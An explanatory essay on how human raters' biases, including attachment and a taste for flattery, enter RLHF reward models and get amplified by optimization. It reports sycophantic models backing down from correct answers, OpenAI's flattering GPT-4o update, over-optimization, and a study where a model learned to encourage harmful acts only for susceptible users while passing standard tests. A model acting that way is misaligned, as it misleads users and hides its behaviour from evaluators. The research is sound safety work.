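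The advantage formula does not fully explain how people treated the virtual dogs. If a dog had taken the alright route twice, taking it again was no better or worse than usual, so its advantage should have been zero, but people gave it average feedback of −18.3. They may also have been comparing the dog's route with the ideal one, or have been annoyed that it had learned nothing from two rounds of feedback. The experiment shows that a dog's history changes the feedback it gets, but not that people calculate an advantage.

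Even a trainer who tried to follow the formula would have to guess the agent's usual behavior from what she has seen. She will give too much credit for an ordinary action if she underestimates the agent, and be disappointed too easily if she overestimates it, perhaps out of pride. A high opinion of the agent could therefore make her feedback harsher, at least while she judges its behavior against her expectations.

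### Teachers who blame themselves

A trainer also has to decide whose fault a mistake was. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, by demonstrating the moves for it to copy. The researchers had programmed the robot to make one obvious mistake, either adding three extra moves or skipping most of a sequence.

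Nine of the 11 participants said afterwards that they had been good teachers, and four of those nine gave their own patience as the reason. The other two said they had not taught well, because the robot did not seem to learn the dance. Four participants partly blamed themselves for the robot's failures, for example because they thought they had skipped a move or not shown it clearly.

Participants were wrong to blame themselves for the programmed mistake, but not necessarily for the others. They sometimes ran moves together, and the camera system sometimes misread them. The study therefore does not show how often people excused the robot without good reason.

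Most participants also judged the robot's ability on weak evidence. Eight of the 11 thought it understood the dance fairly well until it made its first mistake. Five said this was partly because it acknowledged each move with words such as "alright" or "ok", which it did whether or not it went on to dance correctly.

A trainer who thinks a failure was her fault might rate it less harshly than a stranger would. The woman with the customized assistant could read a bad recipe, decide that she had worded her notes badly, and give the answer a thumbs up anyway. Hayes and colleagues did not test whether self-blame had this effect. Their closest evidence was one participant who frowned, sighed and looked away during the robot's dance, then told it that it had danced correctly. That person may have been excusing the robot, or may just have wanted to finish.

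### Choosing differently in order to teach

Feedback can also depend on what a person wants the system to do in future. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Participants considered 24 proposals, some from an AI and some from other people, that offered them $1 to $6 out of $10. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of $3 or less cost them at most 15 cents.

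In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 were told nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). They may have done this because a fairer AI would offer them more money later. So in a second experiment with more than 300 people, some were told that only other people would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves.

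*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments and a repeat session in which participants knew their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still made the changed choices out of habit.

It is less clear whether people were deliberately teaching the AI. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* notes that the researchers did not ask about motives. Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In the 2023 experiments, participants training the AI also saw a picture of a webcam every round, which could have made them feel watched.

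Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate intuition from calculation. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including in some cases their own. A calculating participant would accept low offers, both to take the money and to teach the AI to accept her own low offers later. But participants tended to reject low offers, so Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition when training AI.

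None of these participants rated an AI's behavior or had a reason to feel attached to one. But an AI trained on their choices would learn that people reject unfair offers more often than they normally do.

### Encouragement, credit for progress and affection

Suppose a trainer gives an assistant's answer seven out of ten when it deserves five. She might think praise will help the assistant learn. She might be giving it credit for progress, because last month its answer would have deserved three, or she might be fond of it.

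A trainer who gives an answer a seven to encourage the model or credit its progress may still judge the answer accurately. If a friend asked her how good it was, she could truthfully say it was a five. Her seven is an error only if someone reads it as a score of absolute quality. Affection may also leave her judgment intact, just as a father can love a mug and know that it leaks. But if affection makes her believe the answer is worth seven, she is wrong however anyone reads the score.

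These motives also respond differently to circumstances. A trainer who wants to encourage the assistant has no reason to add points if her rating will never reach it, although the habit might persist, as it did in Treiman's experiments. To give credit for progress, she has to know how the assistant used to behave. That comparison can also make her harsher. If she is used to answers worth seven points, she may give an answer worth five only three. Affection gives her no such reason to mark the assistant down when it gets worse.

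Pairwise comparison removes much of this problem if both answers come from the same version of a model. Suppose one answer is worth 5 and the other 4. A trainer used to answers worth 3 would score them +2 and +1, and a trainer used to answers worth 7 would score them −2 and −3, but both would choose the better answer. Encouragement and fondness also largely cancel out, because they apply to both answers.

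The problem returns if the trainer knows the answers come from different versions. An old version that usually gives answers worth 3 might produce one worth 5, while a new version that usually gives answers worth 7 might produce one worth 6. If she judges each answer against what she expects from that version, she gives the old version's answer +2 and the new version's −1, so she could prefer the worse answer.

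This matters for modern training because RLHF partly descends from this work. Arumugam and colleagues say that TAMER inspired a 2017 method by Christiano and others, which learned a reward model from people's choices between short clips of behavior. A contractor comparing two unlabeled answers has little opportunity to give credit for progress, but an annotator scoring single answers from successive versions has more. If her standards rose as fast as the model improved, her average score would stay the same, and a developer who relied on it would see no progress.

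## How flattery and attachment affect the same ratings

A model can earn higher ratings without giving better answers, for example through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A stranger who enjoys the flattery may rate the model as highly as a user who is attached to it, so a high rating is not evidence of attachment.

### How a taste for agreement gets into a model

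In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user said they liked it or had written it. They also tended to back down when a user questioned a correct answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

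To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairwise comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a formula that predicts which answer the rater chose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

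For each feature, φ is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is a weight estimated from the data, positive if raters tended to choose answers with more of that feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out comparisons. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though its influence was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. When two answers were otherwise alike, raters leaned towards the one that agreed with the user, but they also favored truthful answers and did not prefer flattery to truth in general.

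A reward model trained on such choices will tend to give agreeable answers slightly higher scores. Sharma and colleagues looked for the effect on Claude 2, whose reward model Anthropic had trained partly on human judgments. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more sycophantic in two ways: it gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers generated up to 32 answers to a question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so human preferences were probably only part of the cause.

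It is also unclear why raters chose agreeable answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the annotators behind Anthropic's dataset talked to the models themselves. The user an answer agreed with was therefore also the person rating it, who may have enjoyed being agreed with.

In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowd workers without internet access read a misconception that someone else supposedly believed, then chose between an answer that endorsed it and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. Because the misconception wasn't their own, workers who chose the endorsement probably found it convincing rather than flattering.

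### Sycophancy in newer models

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of models from five families, covering every available stage of training. They found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely dropped an answer when a user objected. Every version with further training dropped answers at least some of the time. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these versions gave up answers they had been confident about as often as those they had been unsure of.

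This further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training on preferences. The result therefore fits Sharma's finding that preferences are not the only cause. All 13 versions were open models, which anyone can download, and the leading closed models of 2026 may behave differently.

Sycophancy may also consist of several tendencies. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed kinds in 948 situations that put a model under social pressure. A classifier using only the model's answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but all three were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. Training might therefore remove one kind and leave another that looks almost the same to a rater.

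*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on sycophancy for not studying how people perceive it. Counting how often a model agrees with people does not show whether they find the agreement kind, insincere or correct.

### How people rate an AI that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, in which a model endorses what the user did rather than a factual claim, and its effects on users. Across 11 models, they found that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

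In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues then describe three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's behavior as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

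The table gives the effect of receiving the sycophantic replies. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute (first experiment) | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |
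| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply from the AI, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Flattery therefore affected their messages as well as their ratings of the AI. Those who read flattering replies do not seem to have recognized the flattery, since they called the AI fair or objective about as often as those who read critical replies did.

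The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate a liking for praise from a dislike of criticism. In the live chat, nobody had established who was in the right. The critical version of GPT-4o must have blamed some people unfairly, and those people had good reason to rate it lower. The imagined disputes are better evidence of misjudgment because Reddit readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong, although those readers may have been mistaken.

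In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the quality of the same text 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written it. Flattery added 0.90 points in the same experiment, so the believed source had a sizable effect of its own. A warmer, more humanlike tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings.

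Participants gave higher ratings to an AI that took their side. Each participant encountered the AI only once, so attachment to it cannot explain these results.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released a highly sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The company published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a more detailed one on May 2.

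The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. One was the new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But OpenAI now believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the clicks probably made the problem worse.

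OpenAI's tests of the new version of GPT-4o mostly gave good results before the release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance on its models was not yet part of that process either. The expert testers who felt that something was slightly off did not report sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favorable test results and user feedback more weight than the testers' concerns.

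OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

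In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, it said the release was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even if users in a trial liked the model.

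OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, and neither account compares the model with one trained without the clicks, so it is hard to tell how much the clicks mattered. The episode is still the clearest case of a developer training on users' approval and getting a more flattering model.

The April update is much weaker evidence about attachment. Some users were attached to GPT-4o, as became clear when OpenAI later withdrew it, but it is unclear from OpenAI's accounts whether such people supplied many of the clicks. The users who tried the update before its release were also new to that version. Cheng's participants preferred flattery after a single conversation, so these users could have preferred it too without being attached to anything.

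OpenAI also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. This could help people who dislike flattery, but others might use it to ask for more flattery.

### What attachment could add

To separate the effects of flattery and attachment, a researcher could ask both strangers and attached users to rate a blunt answer and a flattering one. Suppose strangers give the blunt answer a six and the flattering answer a seven.

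If unattached users give a plain answer a six and a flattering one a seven, attached users might give them a seven and an eight. Attachment would then have added a point to both without making flattery more appealing, and the extra point would cancel out in a pairwise comparison. If attached users instead give them a seven and a nine, attachment has made them more susceptible to flattery, which would also affect their comparisons. They might also give both answers a seven, perhaps because they are fond enough of the model not to need compliments.

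The trials of relationship-seeking AI come closest to testing this, because they measured people's attachment as well as their ratings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the main trial, which recruited 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user.

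After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI had been, on scales from 0 to 100. Each week they also reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which the researchers used as a measure of separation distress.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
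| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment, but people did not rate them as more helpful at any point during the month, even though separation distress increased. People rated them 11 points more engaging in the first conversation and 4 points more engaging in the twentieth.

The choice of topic also had opposite effects on reliance and ratings. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to discuss UK politics. Those who discussed emotional matters came to rely on the AI 8.6 points more but rated it 4.3 points less helpful.

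These results count against the idea that a growing bond makes people overrate everything about a model. However, they are group averages, so they do not show whether the most attached individuals gave the highest ratings. In 45% of participants, liking and separation distress increased together, so these people might have given more generous ratings as they became attached. Another 23% became more attached while liking the AI less. Kirk and colleagues also had no objective measure of helpfulness to check the ratings against.

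The participants had done little to shape the AI, and they used it for a few minutes a day for four weeks, much less time than some people spend with an assistant. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Someone who had written the assistant's notes herself might react differently.

A developer who collects only thumbs-up clicks would miss most of these distinctions, because a click doesn't show whether the user found the answer helpful or pleasant. If people click because they enjoyed the conversation, the developer may conclude that the relationship-seeking versions give better answers. Kirk and colleagues add that developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, when a relationship-seeking AI is most appealing.

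### People who already depend on a companion

People who use AI companions may have stronger bonds with them than participants in a month-long trial. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive, pushes out other relationships or reduces a person's autonomy. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. They found evidence of harm in 10.5% of the conversations.

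Some of these users had lost confidence in their own judgment. Someone who defers to an AI on important decisions may be less likely to notice its bad advice or give it a low rating. This is only a possibility, because Nguyen and colleagues studied what people wrote to their companions rather than how they rated them. People willing to donate their conversations may also differ from other users.

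*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Moore and others in which chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages to people who had been harmed. This does not show whether flattery made people attached or whether attached people invited more of it. Without a similar count for unharmed users, it is also hard to tell whether 70% is unusual.

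### Warmer models make more mistakes

Rewarding warmth may make models less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and AI systems, rewrote the AI's answers to be warmer without changing their content, and trained the models on the results.

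The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user also stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals. Their general knowledge and mathematical ability were mostly unaffected, so the warm models had probably not just become less capable.

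Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the errors.

The errors depended partly on what users said about themselves. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the originals', but the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Expressing closeness to the model made no significant difference, so an attached user would not get worse answers just because she told the model how much it meant to her. But people often turn to a companion for comfort when they are upset, which is when the warm models were least reliable.

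Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments show that warmth can make a model less accurate, but they did not ask users to rate the answers, so we don't know from this work whether users would accept the errors in return for a kinder tone. Kirk's participants found relationship-seeking versions more likeable but not more helpful, so a developer who selected models for likeability could lose accuracy without gaining anything that users regarded as useful.

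### A possible loop between attachment and training

Attachment could reinforce itself if a developer trains on users' ratings. Attached users might rate the model more often or more kindly than others. Training would then favor the behavior that pleased them, and the next version might be better at making people attached. There is evidence for parts of this loop, but nobody has observed all of it in one system.

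| Step | Evidence | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Users become attached to a model | Separation distress rose over four weeks in Kirk's trial | How many of the people who click feedback buttons are attached |
| Attached users rate it more often or more kindly | No direct evidence; relationship-seeking AI did not get higher helpfulness ratings | The whole step |
| Their ratings enter training | OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' clicks | How many of the clicks came from attached users |
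| Training favors what pleased them | Williams and colleagues produced this with simulated users; OpenAI believes that clicks probably increased flattery | Whether real attached users would have the same effect |
| The new model creates more attachment | Relationship-seeking models do this in Kirk's trial | Whether training on attached users' ratings would produce such a model |

Williams and colleagues studied how a small group of unusual raters affects training. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model played a therapist, and users told it about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded the therapist for encouraging them. Background notes implied that these few were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

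When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the notes about users did not describe anyone as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change, because the model behaved badly only with the users it had singled out. A small group of attached users could therefore change how a model treats them without changing its average behavior.

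The experiment did not test whether attached people reward bad advice, because Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to do so. A real woman who depends on a chatbot might be grateful if it talked her out of drinking and furious if it did not. Simulated users are also much more consistent than real ones, who often leave no rating.

To treat an attached user differently, a model would need some sign of her attachment. It usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its answers, but a user's messages can reveal a lot about her, even if the developer removes her name and account number. Nguyen and colleagues found that openly available language models could detect 12 of their 14 signs of overreliance reasonably well. This makes it technically plausible that a model could target attached users, although Nguyen and colleagues explicitly told the models to look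 for those signs.

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The loop would lead to this trend, but developers may also have made their models friendlier on purpose, or trained them on the preferences of strangers. Knox and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that companies that optimize companions for engagement may produce ones that users feel they must protect.

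Even if the loop exists, it might not keep making models more relationship-seeking. In Kirk's trial, appeal and attachment were highest for a moderately relationship-seeking version and lower for the most extreme one. On the trial's scale, where zero is the unmodified model and one is the most relationship-seeking version, the peak was at 0.5 and the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. A developer that followed users' ratings might therefore make its models somewhat more relationship-seeking and then stop.

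## How biased ratings change the trained model

Even if attached users rate a model more favorably than others do, this may not affect training. Part of the bias cancels out when a rater compares two answers, but the rest can grow as the developer optimizes the model. The formula developers use to turn comparisons into scores shows which part cancels out.

### What cancels in a comparison

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

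P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here, x is the prompt, y and y′ are two answers to it, and r(x,y) is a score for how good y is. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′. As in the formula Sharma and colleagues fitted, the logistic function σ turns the total into a probability, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer sees only the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most likely. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

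An attached rater might act on a different score, u, which adds two bonuses to the answer's quality:

u(x,y) = r(x,y) + b·m(y) + c·f(y)

The term m(y) is 1 if the rater's own model wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so b is a fixed bonus for anything her model produces. The term f(y) measures a feature she is fond of, such as a familiar voice, and c is how much it sways her. Nobody has fitted this equation to real raters, but it is useful for working out what each kind of fondness would do.

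If both answers come from her own model, the difference between them is:

u(x,y) − u(x,y′) = r(x,y) − r(x,y′) + c·[f(y) − f(y′)]

The fixed bonus b cancels out, but the feature bonus remains unless both answers have the feature to the same degree. A woman who loves her assistant's jokes would therefore lean towards the answer with the joke.

If y comes from the rater's own model and y′ from another, the full bonus b stays in the equation. Developers often compare answers from different models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes taking the two answers to each prompt from two different models, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, did the same with a pool of 17 models. The bonus matters only if a rater has a model of her own and can recognize its answers.

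A reward model's input is usually the text of an answer, without the name of the model that wrote it. If raters keep favoring one model for its own sake, the reward model will learn to reward whatever is distinctive about that model's style, perhaps its short paragraphs or its habit of ending with a question.

Both bonuses also stay in the score when a rater judges answers one at a time, so a developer who compared two models by their average scores would overrate the one whose raters are attached to it. The fixed bonus does less harm if the developer trains only on scores for one model and every rater adds the same amount, because every answer's score rises equally.

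In a pass-or-fail decision, the bias b lets weaker answers pass. If an answer needs a 7 to pass and deserves a 6.5, a rater who adds one point for her own model will pass it.

### How a worse answer can win

Suppose the better of two answers leads by 0.3 points, but the worse one has a familiar voice, and attached raters add one point for it. Neutral raters choose the worse answer with probability σ(−0.3), or 42.6%. Attached raters put the worse answer ahead by 0.7 points, so they choose it 66.8% of the time.

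The worse answer wins more than half of the votes once about 31% of raters are attached. If 40% are attached, it wins 0.6 × 42.6% + 0.4 × 66.8% = 52.3%. To match this, the reward model has to score the worse answer about 0.09 points above the better one, when it should score it 0.3 points below. Neutral raters are still the majority and still lean towards the better answer, but attached raters lean more strongly towards the worse one.

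The reward model learns the wrong gap between two answers well before the worse answer starts to win the vote. When 20% of raters are attached, the worse answer still loses the vote, but the reward model scores it only 0.10 points lower than the better one.

### What optimization does to the gap

Developers usually train the language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for departing from the original model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. With a penalty of strength λ, the ideal result is:

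π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/λ)

Here, π₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer y, π is the trained model's, and r̂ is the learned reward. Training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their learned rewards. With a weaker penalty (a smaller λ), the same gap changes the odds more.

The table applies this to the two answers in the example, assuming that the original model gives each of them half of the time.

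| Penalty strength (λ) | Worse answer, no attached raters (gap −0.30) | Worse answer, 20% attached (gap −0.10) | Worse answer, 40% attached (gap +0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 47.4% | 52.3% |
| 0.1 | 4.7% | 26.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 11.2% | 85.9% |

With 20% attached, training still improves the model but leaves many more bad answers than it should. With 40% attached, every further step makes the model worse. These percentages are illustrative, because real training only approximates this formula and a real model chooses among a vast number of answers.

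A strong penalty limits the damage, but it also stops the model from learning what the raters got right. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far the model can follow a faulty reward but does not repair it. The paper also notes that some large training runs now leave the penalty out.

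### Over-optimization is a separate problem

A reward can mislead a model even when the raters have made no mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

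Gao and colleagues think this happened mainly because optimization produced answers unlike any the smaller model had learned from. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. In their experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the reward model does not avoid the problem.

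The large reward model's choices were correct by definition in these experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between raters' labels and what people really want would be an additional source of error, which they did not study. Attachment would create such a mismatch. In the example with 40% attached raters, stopping early would reduce the harm, but no amount of training would help, because the learned gap has the wrong sign from the start.

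The two problems could also combine. Attached raters might reward traces of a familiar voice, and optimization might then exaggerate it into a caricature that even they would dislike. Fresh ratings might correct the caricature. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimization, although each round helps less than the last. But if the same attached people supply the new ratings, they will still favor the familiar voice.

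### Why more raters do not remove a shared tilt

Suppose 40% of the raters in the example chose at random rather than out of attachment. The worse answer would win 45.5% of votes on average, and the learned gap would be −0.18. Random choices shrink the gap but do not reverse it, and with enough votes the better answer is almost certain to win.

If 40% of the raters are attached to a model they trained, collecting more votes makes the better answer less likely to win. It would still win by luck about three times in ten with a sample of 100 votes, but almost never with 10,000. A larger sample gives a more exact estimate of what this group prefers on average, which is the worse answer.

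Even when ratings are unbiased, additional comparisons soon bring little benefit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. At that rate, squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. However, the noise affected each label independently and a reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment did not test a bias that raters share.

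Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat biases that raters share more formally. They let the score in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state of mind, then average the resulting preferences over all the states in the data. They hypothesize that raters under sustained distress come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They report no test of this hypothesis, which is not about attachment.

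A small bias in the ratings is enough to change the trained model noticeably. If bias raises an answer's share of votes against another answer from 50% to 53%, the learned gap between their reward scores moves by 0.12 points. With a KL penalty strength of 0.1, training would then more than triple the odds of that answer relative to the other.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar judgments, which makes estimates of a tilt less certain but does not make the tilt itself larger. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1. Together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

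The usual checks could easily miss this bias. Raters who share it agree with one another, so their ratings look reliable. Developers also test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training, but if the same group of raters labeled those comparisons, a reward model that has learned the bias will do well on the test.

### When training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved exactly when optimization makes a trait more common. For a given prompt, let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not. In the notation used above, their theorem is:

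change in the trait's frequency = Cov(g(y), exp(r̂(x,y)/λ)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the original model's answers to the prompt, and Z is the average of exp(r̂/λ) over the same answers. Since Z is always positive, the trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens when answers with the trait tend to have higher values of exp(r̂/λ).

A trait becomes more common under weak optimization if answers with it receive higher rewards on average than answers without it. When optimization is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. If the original model always or never shows a trait, training cannot change how often it appears, however much raters like it.

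Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to the raters. The reward model can learn to favor the trait only from pairs in which one answer has it and the other lacks it, for the same reason that c·f(y) cancels when both answers have the feature equally. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the trait, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that they prefer it to the probability that they don't. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward favors the trait whenever these log-odds average above zero.

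Answers with a familiar voice can win most of the votes and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose the answer with the familiar voice wins 60% of votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where it gives dangerous advice. It wins 54% of votes overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09. A few cases in which nearly everyone rejects the answer with the familiar voice can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for it.

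The theorem holds for any trait, but the experiments by Shapira and colleagues tested agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the belief. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. As the theory predicts, generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

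A trait can also spread when raters have no preference for it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to include the word "AI". The rater, GPT-4.1, chose the better answers and had no preference for the word. Training raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to nearly 100%, because the reward model had learned to reward the word as well as the quality. People who judged the same kind of pairs also mostly chose the answers with the word.

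Raters who give their own model a fixed bonus could spread its habits in the same way whenever they compare it with other models. But Hahm and colleagues deliberately tied the word to quality, and the effect was much weaker in models without that link. Training two such models on the biased comparisons raised the word's frequency from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

They also found that the word spread when only 5% of the comparisons favored it, compared with the 31% needed in the worked example. In that example, neutral and attached raters vote on the same pair of answers, so their votes compete. Hahm and colleagues mixed their biased pairs with ordinary comparisons, most of which probably did little to lower the reward model's score for the word. A small group of attached raters could therefore have a large effect if nobody else rates the feature they like.

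### Giving less weight to biased choices

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for biased raters during training. They multiplied the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how reliable a choice is. Developers normally use the same number for every comparison, which rescales all the score differences but cannot reverse a wrong one. Horter and colleagues instead had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and gave less weight to choices that seemed biased.

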